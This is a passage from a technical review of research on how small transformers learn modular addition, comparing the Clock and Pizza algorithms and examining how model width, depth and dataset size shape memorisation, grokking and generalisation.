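On the circle with k = 1, the pairs (9, 10), (5, 14) and (0, 19) all add up to 19, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. The pair (30, 48) adds up to 78, which is also 19 modulo 59, and its midpoint is on the same line. Each answer has its own line, and the points closer to that line than to any other form two thin slices on opposite sides of the centre, which is why the algorithm is called Pizza.

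The network now has to find out which line the midpoint is on and ignore which side of the centre it is on. It can do both with absolute values, because

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos(2t)

with an error of at most about 0.17. Taking absolute values removes the sign, and the formula doubles the angle from w(a+b)/2 to w(a+b). Two MLP neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = (x)₊ + (−x)₊. The result is

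Pizza logit for c = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Clock logit times an extra factor, which is the distance of the midpoint from the centre.

### Where the Pizza is weak

For modulus 59 and frequency 1, the extra factor is |cos(π(a−b)/59)|. It is about 0.999 when a and b differ by 1. When they differ by 29, it is about 0.03, because the two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle and their midpoint is almost at the centre, where all the lines meet.

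The right answer still has the highest logit, but its lead is tiny. With the Clock formula, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours on the circle score 0.9943, a lead of 0.0057. When the two inputs differ by 29, the Pizza formula shrinks it to about 0.00015. A small error anywhere else in the network could change the answer.

Several circles together solve this problem, because each has its weak spot at a different place. One of the trained Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues examined used the frequencies 17, 3 and 44. According to the formula, the extra factor on each circle is:

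| Difference between a and b | Frequency 17 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 29 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

In every row, at least one circle has a factor well above zero. The network adds up the logits from all its circles, so the strong circles make up for the weak ones.

Zhong and colleagues tested this by deleting everything from the embeddings except chosen circles. With one circle left, the network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between a and b. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. A Clock network got 100% right with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle did not depend on the difference between a and b.

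The Pizza network also had three extra circles, each at twice the frequency of one of the main ones. Two numbers opposite each other on a main circle are close together on its extra circle, so the extra circle is strongest where the main one is weakest. These circles mattered more early in training. Removing one from a partly trained network cut its accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%, while removing them from the finished network cut it only from 100% to 99.7%.

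### Turning attention down and width up

The two algorithms give the same answer to all 3,481 questions, so we cannot tell them apart by their answers alone. Zhong and colleagues instead used two measurements of the logits.

The first measure is gradient symmetricity, the average similarity between a logit's response to a small change in the embedding of a and its response to a small change in the embedding of b. A value of 1 means the two responses are identical. If the logit depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, as in the Pizza algorithm, the responses are equal. If it depends on a product, they usually differ, because the slope of x × y is y with respect to x and x with respect to y. Gradient symmetricity was 0.99 for an example Pizza network and 0.33 for an example Clock network.

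The second is distance irrelevance, which tests for the extra factor in the Pizza formula:

distance irrelevance = (average spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same a − b) / (its spread among all pairs)

A value near 0 means that the difference between a and b almost determines the logit. The two example networks scored 0.17 (Pizza) and 0.85 (Clock).

They then trained many one-layer transformers with a dial, the attention rate α, that replaces the attention weights with

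α × (learned weights) + (1 − α) × 1

At α = 1 the network uses ordinary attention. At α = 0 every position attends equally to both inputs, so attention can only add them, and the MLP block has to do the rest of the computation. Each network had a randomly chosen α and a randomly chosen width between 32 and 512. The MLP block grew with the width, from 128 to 2,048 neurons. The analysis included only networks that answered every held-out question correctly.

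Networks with circular embeddings ran the Pizza algorithm at low attention rates and the Clock algorithm at high rates, with a clear switch between them at width 128. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate to use the Clock, and the boundary between the two algorithms was almost straight. After several tries, training transformers of width 1,024 with ordinary attention also produced one that both measurements classified as Pizza.

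They attribute this to width strengthening the MLP block more than it strengthens attention. A wider MLP block produces longer lists of numbers, but an attention weight is still a single number. If the MLP block can do more of the computation, the product that attention supplies becomes less necessary. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately. Their sweep changed the stream, the attention heads and the MLP block together, so we can't tell which of these moved the boundary.

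The boundary does not apply to every network in the sweep. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings by Zhong and colleagues' standard, compared with 10%, 12% and 6% of those with 2, 3 and 4 layers. The rest placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add. Deeper networks were therefore less likely to learn either of the two algorithms, but the comparison is imperfect because they all had width 128, while the one-layer group included other widths. The standard was also strict, so some of the excluded networks may have had nearly circular embeddings.

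### The same disc in both networks

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the two algorithms are the same. They downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, one of each type, and grouped the MLP neurons by frequency. They then plotted the values going into each group for all 3,481 inputs at once.

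In both networks, the inputs formed a filled disc, as expected if attention averages the points. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in each network. If attention had added the angles, the inputs would have formed a ring, with all pairs that have the same sum at the same point.

They explain this with a formula for a single neuron, which they call a simple neuron:

input to the neuron = cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

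The angles φ and ψ are the neuron's phases, which set the values of a and b that it responds to most. If φ = ψ in every neuron of a group, the group's activations depend only on the sum of the two points, which gives the disc. If the phases are unrelated, the activations depend on the two points separately, which gives a torus, the surface of a doughnut. They prove that, under some conditions on the phases, these are the only two possibilities, so the Clock's ring cannot occur.

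This proof relies heavily on the assumption that all neurons are simple. A neuron that read the angle of a + b would not have this form, so the assumption already comes close to excluding the Clock. There is a lot of evidence that trained networks satisfy it. The experiments trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which input pair excited each neuron most. With ordinary attention and with constant attention, these pairs clustered where a is close to b, as expected if the phases are equal. On a statistical measure of distance, the two attention designs were at least five times as close to each other as either was to the design that formed a torus, an MLP that receives the two embeddings side by side.

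They also found an exception that occurred only with ordinary attention, where a few first-layer neurons had an additional term that does depend on the angle of the sum. They conclude that attention does multiply, but too weakly to do most of the computation. In networks with two or three layers, a ring did form in both attention designs, but only from the second layer on.

### What is left of the 2023 result

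Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recomputed the two 2023 measurements on their own networks, using every combination of inputs and answer instead of a random sample of 100. Networks with ordinary and constant attention overlapped on both, so neither measurement can reliably sort a single network into one of two types. They overlapped less on gradient symmetricity, where the statistical distance between the two groups was 0.78, than on distance irrelevance, where it was 0.21. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe the two kinds of transformer as very close on all measures, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.78 distance, since they also call it a very strong difference.

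Distance irrelevance has another problem, which Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, had already found. They trained transformers with constant attention, which cannot multiply in the attention step, and expected logits that follow the Pizza formula. In the network they studied most closely, the Pizza formula fitted the logits with an R² of 0.86 (1 would be a perfect fit), but the Clock formula fitted with 0.98. The reason was a second, weaker wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. It contributes

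−cos(w(a−b)) × cos(w(a + b − c))

up to a constant. When a and b are opposite each other, cos(w(a−b)) is close to −1, so this term raises the right answer exactly where the Pizza's own factor is close to zero. The doubled circles in the 2023 Pizza network do the same job. A network can therefore average the two points and still produce logits that look like the Clock's.

The strength of this correction may depend on the training settings. Zhong and colleagues suspected that weight decay made the doubled circles fade during training, and they used a weight decay 200 times as strong as Yip and colleagues did. If they are right, the same algorithm could score differently on distance irrelevance in the two studies.

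The results of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues cast doubt on what the measured boundary means. They did not vary the width, so they did not retest the boundary, and researchers have not shown that it was wrong. In 2023 it looked like a switch between two algorithms, but it may instead mark a gradual change in how strongly the logits depend on the difference between a and b, or in how much multiplication attention does. Zhong and colleagues had themselves suggested that some networks near the boundary are hybrids, with some circles running one algorithm and some the other. Their circle-deletion experiment also still needs an explanation. Deleting circles made the Pizza network fail at particular differences but did not do this to the Clock network, and this contrast remains even if the inputs to the two networks' MLP neurons have the same shape.

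### When two circuits are one algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) gives a third description, which covers all of these networks. It is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both. The theorem applies here because 91 = 7 × 13.

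The number 59 is prime, so it can't be split up like this, but a network can do something similar with circles. A neuron on the circle with frequency 17 responds to a stretch of neighbouring numbers, and on this circle the neighbours differ by 7. On the circles with frequencies 3 and 44, the neighbours differ by 20 and by 4. If the right answer is 19, the three circles might narrow it down to:

- frequency 17: 5, 12, **19**, 26, 33
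- frequency 3: 38, 58, **19**, 39, 0
- frequency 44: 11, 15, **19**, 23, 27

Only 19 is on all three lists. In a real network the lists have no sharp edges, since the logits fall off gradually to either side, but adding the logits has the same effect. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies a network needs for a comfortable margin grows only as the logarithm of the modulus, and the number in trained networks grew the same way. With the composite modulus 66, the networks tended to learn frequencies that share a factor with it, as we would expect if they were learning something like the exact theorem.

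Both the Clock and the Pizza fit this description, because both use several circles and add up the logits. But almost any network whose neurons respond in waves would fit it too, and McCracken and colleagues note in their proof that all such neurons satisfy the theorem. Their main evidence is that the neurons do respond in waves, across many training settings, moduli and depths. The description explains why the networks resemble each other, but it doesn't distinguish networks that multiply from networks that average.

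The disagreement is therefore partly about the word "algorithm". Zhong and colleagues use it for the computation on a single circle, from the two embeddings to that circle's contribution to the logits. McCracken and colleagues use it for the strategy of the whole network, and compare it to a method for searching a graph, which stays the same whether the unvisited points are stored in a linked list or a queue. They also refer to the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical details of how it carries out that procedure. It isn't obvious whether the choice between multiplying and averaging is part of the procedure or one of the physical details.

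The disc is a stronger objection to the 2023 result than the remainder theorem is, because it concerns the same level of description that Zhong and colleagues used. If attention in their Clock network mostly averages the two points, their account of that network was wrong, however we define an algorithm.

Depth also affects how many frequencies the whole network learns. An MLP with one hidden layer and no embedding table learns about half as many frequencies as the modulus, which would be 29 for the modulus 59. When McCracken and colleagues added a second hidden layer or a trainable embedding table, the networks learned only a handful. They do not know why. Their theory shows that a handful is enough, but that using every frequency gives the largest margin.

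### What extra neurons may buy

In a network with constant attention, the MLP block has to turn the angle w(a+b)/2 into w(a+b). Yip and colleagues worked out how hundreds of neurons do this together. Each neuron i has a phase φᵢ. Leaving out the distance factor, it computes

(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φᵢ))₊

and adds this to the logit of each answer c with a weight proportional to cos(wc + 2φᵢ). The output phase is double the input phase, and this doubles the angle. If there were infinitely many neurons with phases spread evenly around the circle, their sum would be an integral with an exact value:

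∫ (cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ))₊ × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π. Up to a constant, this is the Clock logit, and multiplying it by the distance factor gives the Pizza logit.

A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates each integral, much as adding up thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. The neuron's phase determines the rectangle's position, and the size of its weights determines the rectangle's width. The most closely studied network had 512 neurons and four main frequencies, so each integral had somewhat more than a hundred rectangles. The error was between 3% and 5% of the integral's typical size.

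The analysis was repeated on 150 more networks with different random starting weights. In 100 of the 151 networks, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency. In those 100, the measured errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies. The explanation seems to cover most networks of this kind, but not all. Only 54 of the 100 had phases that were spread roughly evenly.

This suggests another effect of width. More neurons mean more and thinner rectangles, so a wider network could run the same algorithm more accurately. Yip and colleagues trained networks of only one size, so this is an inference from their account and not something they measured. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, provides some support. He built networks with one hidden layer by hand for the modulus 97, with cosine waves as weights and random phases. All of them follow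 the same rule, and only the number of neurons differs:

| Neurons | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16 | 4% |
| 64 | 37% |
| 128 | 75% |
| 256 | 98% |
| 512 | 99.99% |

A trained network can choose its phases better than at random, so it may need fewer neurons than this. The shape of the weights also affects accuracy. When Swaroop trained networks with 256 neurons, their input weights looked more like square waves, which jump between a high and a low value. Hand-built networks with square input waves were more accurate at every width he tried, reaching 44% instead of 37% with 64 neurons.

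McCracken and colleagues found that neurons in narrow trained networks often mix a second frequency into their main one. This becomes rarer as the network gets wider, so a single wave describes each neuron better. The added width changes how cleanly the network carries out an algorithm, both in designs that were supposed to run the Clock and in those that were supposed to run the Pizza.

Both effects could contribute to the boundary that Zhong and colleagues found. If averaging two points works badly with few neurons because the rectangles are too coarse, narrow networks would gain more from any multiplication that attention can provide, and wide ones could do without it. Testing this would require repeating the sweep over width and attention rate while recording the neurons' phases, and varying the MLP's size separately from the width of the residual stream.

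## Memorising the data or learning the rule, by model size

The networks in the previous section all learned to add, but in different ways. A network can also fit its training sums by memorising the answers. Whether it does this, and for how long, depends on its size and the amount of training data. Researchers have explained whether a network memorises or learns the rule by the size of the weights each solution needs and, more recently, by how long each solution takes to learn.

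### How much data makes the rule cheaper

Varma and colleagues argue that weight decay favours the solution with smaller weights, which implies a critical dataset size. Storing the answers takes smaller weights than the rule when the dataset is below this size, and larger weights when it is above. They tested this in 2023 on one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113.

To measure how large the weights must be for memorising alone, they trained networks on random labels, which have no rule to find. For the rule, they used networks that had trained on a lot of data and drew over 95% of their logit strength from the wave patterns of the modular addition algorithm. As they had predicted, memorising took larger weights as the dataset grew, and the rule did not. The size of the weights varied a lot between random starts, possibly because some sets of frequencies are more efficient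 than others.

They then took networks that had learned the rule from all the data and continued training them on only part of it. When that part was small enough, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, even though the networks had received no new information and could have kept the rule. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. The drop was sharp and came at the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay they tried, as the theory predicts, because the strength of weight decay does not change which solution has the smaller penalty.

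Near the critical dataset size, the memorising and generalising solutions are about equally efficient, and a network can end up with a mixture of the two. Such mixtures were hard to produce, and of 200 networks trained from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least 6 clearly ended with partial generalisation.

The main gap in this account is that grokking also happens without weight decay, although it is slower and harder to produce. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself favours efficient solutions, but more weakly than weight decay does. Their theory is about the amount of data and does not predict what happens as the network grows.

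### A map by network size and data size

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, added network size. They trained one-layer transformers on the same task, with widths from 32 to 64 and between 2,000 and 4,000 of the 12,769 possible sums, using 11 random starts for each combination. A network of width 64 generalised almost perfectly from 3,000 examples, while one of width 32 needed 4,000. The critical dataset size therefore falls as the network gets wider. The number of random labels a network can memorise rises with width, so the two trends cross and divide the combinations into four regimes:

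| Regime | Amount of training data | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | More than the network can memorise | Width 8, 3,000 sums | Memorises some of the data, then learns part of the rule |
| Ungrokking | Less than the critical size | Width 32, 2,600 sums | Memorises everything and never generalises |
| Semi-grokking | Near the critical size | Width 32, 3,000 sums | Memorises, then generalises partially |
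| Grokking | Above the critical size, but still possible to memorise | Width 64, 3,000 sums | Memorises, then generalises almost fully |

Progression and grokking look similar on a plot of test accuracy, but they have different causes. In progression, the network is too small to memorise its data, so it can only reduce its training error further by learning the rule, and its weights grow as it does so. In grokking, the network has already memorised its data and has almost no training error left to reduce. It switches to the rule because the rule needs smaller weights, and its weights shrink.

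The map implies that a larger network can be worse when there is little data. With 2,600 training sums, accuracy on new sums first rose with width, then fell to zero for widths between about 24 and 40, and then rose again. This pattern is called double descent, after the two stretches in which the error falls. With 3,000 sums accuracy only dipped, and with 4,000 or 5,000 it rose steadily with width. Huang and colleagues also predicted that a harder rule would deepen the dip. When they changed the task to (a + b)² modulo 113, accuracy with 3,000 examples fell to zero at width 24, which had not happened for plain addition.

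The experiments are much weaker evidence about why wider networks need less data. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the efficiency of the two solutions, but they recorded accuracy at the end of training and did not measure how large each solution's weights have to be at each width. A difference in how fast the solutions develop could produce a similar map.

### Timing memorising and generalising separately

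Song and Ye measured speed directly on modular division, in which a/b is the number that gives a when multiplied by b. Modulo 7, for example, 4/6 is 3, because 3 × 6 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 4.

Division modulo a prime is equivalent to subtracting exponents. For example, the powers of 3 modulo 7, starting from 3^0, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, which covers every number except 0. Since 4 is 3^4 and 6 is 3^3, 4/6 is 3^1, which is 3. A network can therefore place the numbers on circles in the order of their exponents and use the same kind of waves as for addition. The trained networks relied on such waves. Across ten of them, deleting the four to nine strongest waves from the output weights cut median accuracy from 99.5% to 53.4%, while keeping only those waves left it at 94.0%. Deleting the same number of other waves at random made almost no difference.

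The networks were transformers with two layers, one attention head and widths from 10 to 1,000. Their MLP blocks use three matrices instead of two, so the parameter count for modulus p is

parameters = 32 × width² + (2p + 9) × width

which for modulus 113 runs from about 5,600 to 32 million. Each network trained on half of all the pairs, and the other half served as the test. Song and Ye then defined two times, both in epochs, meaning passes through the training set:

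- The memorisation time is how long a network takes to reach 99% training accuracy on random data that hold as much information as the real training set.
- The generalisation time is how long it takes to reach 99% accuracy on unseen divisions.

For modulus 113, the training set has 6,328 pairs. The vocabulary has 115 tokens (113 numbers and two other symbols), so storing one arbitrary answer takes log₂ 115 ≈ 6.85 bits and storing them all takes about 43,300 bits. Song and Ye measured network capacity by training small networks on increasing amounts of random data and recording the most that each one stored. This maximum grew by 0.785 bits per parameter, so memorising the training set should take about 55,000 parameters, which corresponds to a width of 38.

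The exact figure depends on the measuring procedure. Song and Ye earlier used 2.16 bits per parameter, which would put the requirement near 20,000 parameters. Neither figure marks the size at which grokking starts, because networks well above both had room to memorise all the data and still generalised without delay.

How quickly a network memorises depends on how full it is. If f is the number of bits to store divided by the network's capacity, the measured times for all ten moduli fell roughly on one curve:

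memorisation time ≈ 12.068 × exp(11.109 × f) epochs

For modulus 113 this gives:

| Share of capacity filled | Parameters | Approximate width | Epochs to memorise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 138,000 | 62 | 1,030 |
| 20% | 276,000 | 89 | 111 |
| 10% | 552,000 | 128 | 37 |
| 5% | 1,100,000 | 182 | 21 |

Doubling the width from about 62 to 128 quadruples the parameters and makes memorising 28 times faster. The formula agrees well with some separate runs at this modulus. Two networks of width 64 took 814 epochs on average, and the formula gives 801. Two networks of width 216 took 17 epochs on average, and the formula gives 18.

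The formula breaks down when the data fill about half of the network's capacity. At width 56 it gives about 2,700 epochs, but the two networks that Song and Ye trained for longer took 10,416 and 11,724 epochs to memorise their data. At width 52, neither of two networks had memorised its data after 30,000 epochs. The fit leaves out every run that did not memorise its data within 5,000 epochs, about a quarter of all runs, so it makes memorising look easier for small networks than it is.

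### Where the delay begins

The generalisation time also falls as the network grows, but less steeply at first. Song and Ye fitted

generalisation time ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11) epochs

where P is the parameter count. This leads to three regimes. The smallest networks fit neither the training data nor the test data within the training budget. In middling networks generalising is faster than memorising, and training and test accuracy rise together. In large networks memorising is faster, so they fit the training data first and generalise later.

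If this explanation is right, the delay should begin at the size where the two times are equal. Song and Ye checked this for ten prime moduli from 97 to 139, counting a network size as grokking only if all ten random starts reached 99% training accuracy before 98% test accuracy. Ranking the moduli by the size where the times crossed gave almost the same order as ranking them by the size where grokking began (rank correlation 0.988). But grokking began at about 32% fewer parameters than the crossing. For modular addition the gap was about 59%, so the correction has to be measured separately in each setting.

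Their measurements suggest that the gap arises because networks fit the real training data sooner than random data. For modulus 113 at width 62, the formulas give about 1,030 epochs to memorise random data and about 190 to generalise, so the network should generalise without a delay. Yet all ten networks of this width had a delay of at least two epochs, which means they must have fitted the real data much sooner than they could have fitted random data. A network that has half learned the rule already gets some training examples right and has fewer left to memorise, which probably explains most of the difference.

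A delay of two epochs is also very mild grokking. At this modulus it amounts to about 26 weight updates, whereas the delays in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* run to tens of thousands. Song and Ye's threshold predicts the size at which a delay first appears reliably, and many networks just above it barely show grokking in the usual sense.

The scoring method matters for delays this short. Training accuracy came from predictions made during each epoch with dropout on, which randomly switches off part of the network. Test accuracy came from the end of the epoch, with dropout off. When they scored the random-data runs at the end of each epoch with dropout off, the networks reached memorisation two to fourteen times sooner by this measure, and the difference was largest for the narrow ones. Some of the mid-sized networks that appear to generalise at once may therefore have fitted their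 training data a little earlier than recorded.

This map differs from that of Huang and colleagues, in which mid-sized networks could memorise all the training data and never generalise. Most of the difference probably comes from the amount of data. Song and Ye trained on half of the possible pairs, while the networks that failed in the earlier study were trained on about a fifth. When Huang and colleagues used 4,000 or 5,000 sums (31% or 39% of the total), the failures disappeared, and some networks reached near-perfect training and test accuracy without first memorising all the training data.

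### A predicted limit near modulus 168

A larger modulus means more data to memorise, so the network has to be larger before it can memorise quickly. But a network that large also generalises quickly. Song and Ye used their formulas to check whether there is a modulus at which memorising is never faster than generalising. They refitted the memorisation curve to a different range of the data, which gave 2.94 × exp(15.5 × f). With this curve, the memorisation and generalisation times stop crossing at a modulus of about 168, with an uncertainty range from 149 to 193, and above that limit no network of any size should grok consistently.

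They had fitted the formulas only on moduli up to 139, so larger moduli tested the predictions. At 193, 197 and 199, no network size they tried had a delay in all ten networks. They tried 19 widths at each of 197 and 199. But five network sizes above the predicted limit did grok consistently, three at modulus 173, one at 181 and one at 191.

The result also depends heavily on the requirement that all ten networks show a delay. At modulus 197 and width 316, eight of the ten showed one, of one or two epochs. At 199, 30 of the 190 runs had a delay. Song and Ye also measured the two times directly at six moduli from 173 to 197, and the curves still crossed at all six, although according to the formulas they should not. So the range of sizes that grok narrows as the modulus grows, but there is little evidence of a sharp limit at 168.

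The formulas did better on a related prediction, that grokking should return when networks train on a smaller share of the pairs because there is less to memorise. At modulus 197, with five networks trained at each size, consistent delays began at about 760,000 parameters with 40% of the pairs, 214,000 with 30% and 107,000 with 25%.

### Do wider networks generalise faster?

The effect of model size depends on whether we count from the start of training or from when the network has fitted its training data.

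Measured from the start of training, wider networks generalise sooner, at least while they are small. The fitted formula predicts that doubling the width lets a network generalise in less than a quarter of the time. At modulus 113, the formula was fitted to widths from about 22 to 85, and above this range the gain nearly disappears. Song and Ye trained one network at each of four widths from 64 to 512, and the trend was only about a 22% reduction in time for an eightfold increase in width. The time did not fall steadily with width, so this figure is rough. In the widest networks, both training and test accuracy improved more slowly. All widths used the same learning rate, which becomes a problem in very wide networks.

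The delay between fitting the training data and generalising grows with width. At modulus 139, the shortest delay among ten networks was one or two epochs at widths near 96, and 9 to 12 epochs at widths from 220 to 230. Memorisation and generalisation both take less time in wider networks, but memorisation time falls faster. A wider network can therefore generalise earlier than a narrower one and still show more grokking.

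Memorisation and generalisation times explain which solution appears first, but not why a network would give up a memorised solution that already fits the data. Explaining that still requires efficiency, or some other reason for training to favour the rule. Without weight decay, Song and Ye could locate both the crossing and the start of consistent delays for only two of six moduli. This confirms that weight decay is not strictly necessary, but these networks still used dropout, which may also favour the rule.

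### Depth

Song and Ye also tried networks with 2 to 10 layers and roughly equal parameter counts. They could locate both the crossing and the start of grokking in only 2 of 25 cases, which is too few to draw conclusions about the effect of depth.

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, from March 2026, compared depths in plain MLPs that learned addition modulo 97 from 20% of the pairs:

| Network | Networks that generalised | Delay after fitting the training data |
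|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, width 256 | 4 of 5 | 20,000 to 210,000 steps |
| 4 layers, width 256 | 0 of 5 | none generalised |
| 8 layers, width 512, with residual connections | 3 of 5 | 24,000 to 48,000 steps |
| 4 layers, width 512, other training settings | 5 of 5 | 40,000 to 54,000 steps |

The study concludes that depth has a non-monotonic effect, and that deeper networks need stabilising features such as residual connections. The last row casts doubt on this conclusion, because plain four-layer networks without residual connections generalised every time once they were wider and trained with a higher learning rate and weaker weight decay. The eight-layer networks differed from the four-layer ones in width, residual connections, normalisation and a cap on the size of updates, so we can't attribute their success to depth or to any one of these features.

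The paper also gives two incompatible explanations for the four-layer failure: that the memorised solution was too entrenched, and that strong weight decay stopped the networks from memorising. The results list no time at which these networks fitted their training data, which suggests the second. Each row covers only five networks, so the difference between 3 and 4 successes is not meaningful, and a single slow run accounts for most of the two-layer networks' average delay of 72,000 steps.

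### When more data slows learning down

The theories above predict that more data makes a network favour the rule over memorisation, but they do not predict that the network learns the rule faster. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, May 2026) found a task where more data does not speed up learning the rule.

The task is to run the Needleman-Wunsch algorithm, which biologists use to align two DNA sequences. It fills in a table of scores, each of which depends on three neighbouring scores. The networks read two strings of five letters and had to write out the whole 6 × 6 table without a mistake. They needed the fewest updates to reach high accuracy on new strings when the dataset was of intermediate size, and larger datasets made them slower. In three-digit multiplication, more data helped at first and then made little difference.

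These experiments are mainly about the amount of data. The networks had four to six layers, and width increased with depth, so the effects of the two can't be separated. The slowdown appeared at each of these sizes. The reported times average only the runs that reached the target within 50,000 updates.

So and colleagues added four random bits to the end of each table to measure how much the networks were memorising. No rule predicts these bits, so the network must memorise them for each example. With large datasets, the networks learned the long table before the four bits, and the bits took longer to learn as the data grew. Early in training, the share of training tables a network got right was roughly the share of new tables it got right plus the share of random endings it had memorised. We would expect this if the network solves some training examples with a partial rule and memorises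 others at the same time.

Song and Ye have similar evidence from one network of width 128. By epoch 40, the waves that it ended up using were already twice as strong as average. The network fitted the training data at epoch 55 and generalised at epoch 95. A network can therefore start forming the rule before it has fitted the training data, even though its training accuracy rises before its test accuracy.

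So and colleagues think the slowdown comes partly from the growing difficulty of memorising and partly from weaker chance correlations in the data. One of their examples is Rule 90, in which each cell in a row of zeros and ones becomes 1 if its two neighbours differ and 0 if they are the same. Over all possible rows, neither neighbour alone predicts the result. But in a small random sample, one neighbour will match the result slightly more often than not, and gradient descent can use this correlation to start learning. In a large sample, these correlations average out. When So and colleagues added such biases to the training data, the networks generalised sooner to unbiased test data.

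It also matters whether we measure time in epochs or updates. By Song and Ye's formula, a network of fixed size needs about 15% fewer epochs at modulus 139 than at modulus 97, but about 1.6 times as many updates, because each epoch has nearly twice as many. Unlike the alignment experiment, this compares different tasks, but here too, more data means more training work.

### Beyond arithmetic

The claim that increasing a network's size speeds up memorising more than learning is older than the grokking experiments. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found in *A closer look at memorization in deep networks* that adding capacity sped up the fitting of noise more than the fitting of real data.

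Most real training data contain both regularities and arbitrary facts. To imitate this, Huang and colleagues trained networks on 3,000 modular additions together with 3,000 to 6,000 subtractions that had random answers. The networks ranged from one layer of width 64 to eight layers of width 1,024. Accuracy on new additions stayed near zero until the network was about 1,570 times as large as one that learns addition alone. They argue that the random answers force the network to keep memorising, so only a very large network has spare capacity to learn the rule. Giving the two tasks separate parameters reduced the size needed. The factor of 1,570 is rough because they report the best of three runs at each size and changed depth and width together.

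Reasoning over facts can produce the opposite result. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked transformers are implicit reasoners*, found that transformers can learn to combine stored facts without writing out the steps, but only through grokking. In 2025, Wang, Tan and colleagues varied model size in a related task. They trained language models from scratch on synthetic knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts that link pairs of items, and tested them on missing facts that follow from several others. For example, if the training data include the facts that Ann's mother is Beth and Beth's brother is Carl, the model should infer that Ann's uncle is Carl.

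Larger models reasoned better over the graph up to an optimal size and worse beyond it. Wang, Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to excessive memorisation. The optimal size grew with the complexity of the graph, at about 125 parameters per bit (0.008 bits per parameter). This figure measures how much information there is to reason over in the graph, so it is not comparable with Song and Ye's 0.785 bits, which measures how many random labels a network can store.

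This seems to conflict with the results from Huang and colleagues' mixed task, where only the largest networks learned the rule. Both results could hold if accuracy rises, falls and rises again as models grow, as it did for modular addition with little data. The knowledge graph models might then be in the range of sizes where accuracy falls. This is still a guess, and the tasks differ in many other ways.

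In language models, the evidence on memorising is much clearer than the evidence on learning rules. *Memorization without overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022) measured how much of their training text models could reproduce exactly. Larger models memorised text faster in every setting. They also memorised more before overfitting and forgot less during training. Song and Ye use their capacity curve to explain the faster memorising, since the same text fills a smaller share of a larger model's capacity.

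This explanation may not carry over to full-scale training. Song and Ye's curve covers data that fill between 2% and 51% of a network's capacity. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could store about 450 megabytes of arbitrary information, far less than the text such models usually train on. They found that models memorise until they are full, and that generalisation improves once the data exceed this capacity. But in Song and Ye's experiments, networks with plenty of spare capacity could also generalise at once, provided that memorising was slow enough.

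## Very wide networks and the scaling of learning rates

An experimenter who widens a network also has to decide how to rescale its initial weights and its learning rate, the number that sets how far each training step moves the weights. Song and Ye used the same learning rate at all widths. Others retune it at each width or shrink it by a formula. These choices can change what a wide network learns, so widening a network can mean several different experiments. The main difference between them is whether the network's features, the values its neurons compute from an input, change during training or stay close to their random starting point.

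### Why width upsets the settings

A neuron in a layer of width n adds up n terms, each a weight times an input value. The initial weights are random, so many of the terms cancel and the sum grows only as √n. Practitioners usually make the typical size of the initial weights proportional to 1/√n, which keeps the sum the same size at every width.

Gradient descent moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error, so the effects of these changes add up instead of cancelling, and their sum grows in proportion to the width n. Going from width 100 to width 10,000 multiplies the random sum by 10 but the effect of training by 100. A learning rate that suits a narrow network can therefore be far too high for a wide one. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. They trained transformers of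 many widths in the conventional way with a single learning rate, and the widest ones failed to learn.

A parameterisation is a rule for how the initial weights, the output and the learning rate scale with width. Two parameterisations can be identical at one width but lead to very different networks as the width grows.

### Two limits

A network with one hidden layer of N neurons is enough to show the difference:

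output = (c / N) × [a₁φ(w₁·x) + a₂φ(w₂·x) + … + a_Nφ(w_N·x)]

Here x is the input, wᵢ are the input weights of neuron i, φ is the nonlinear function, c is the output scale, and each aᵢ is fixed at +1 or −1.

Suppose training has to change the output by 1. If each neuron's value changes by d in the helpful direction, the output changes by (c/N) × N × d = c × d. Each neuron therefore has to change by 1/c.

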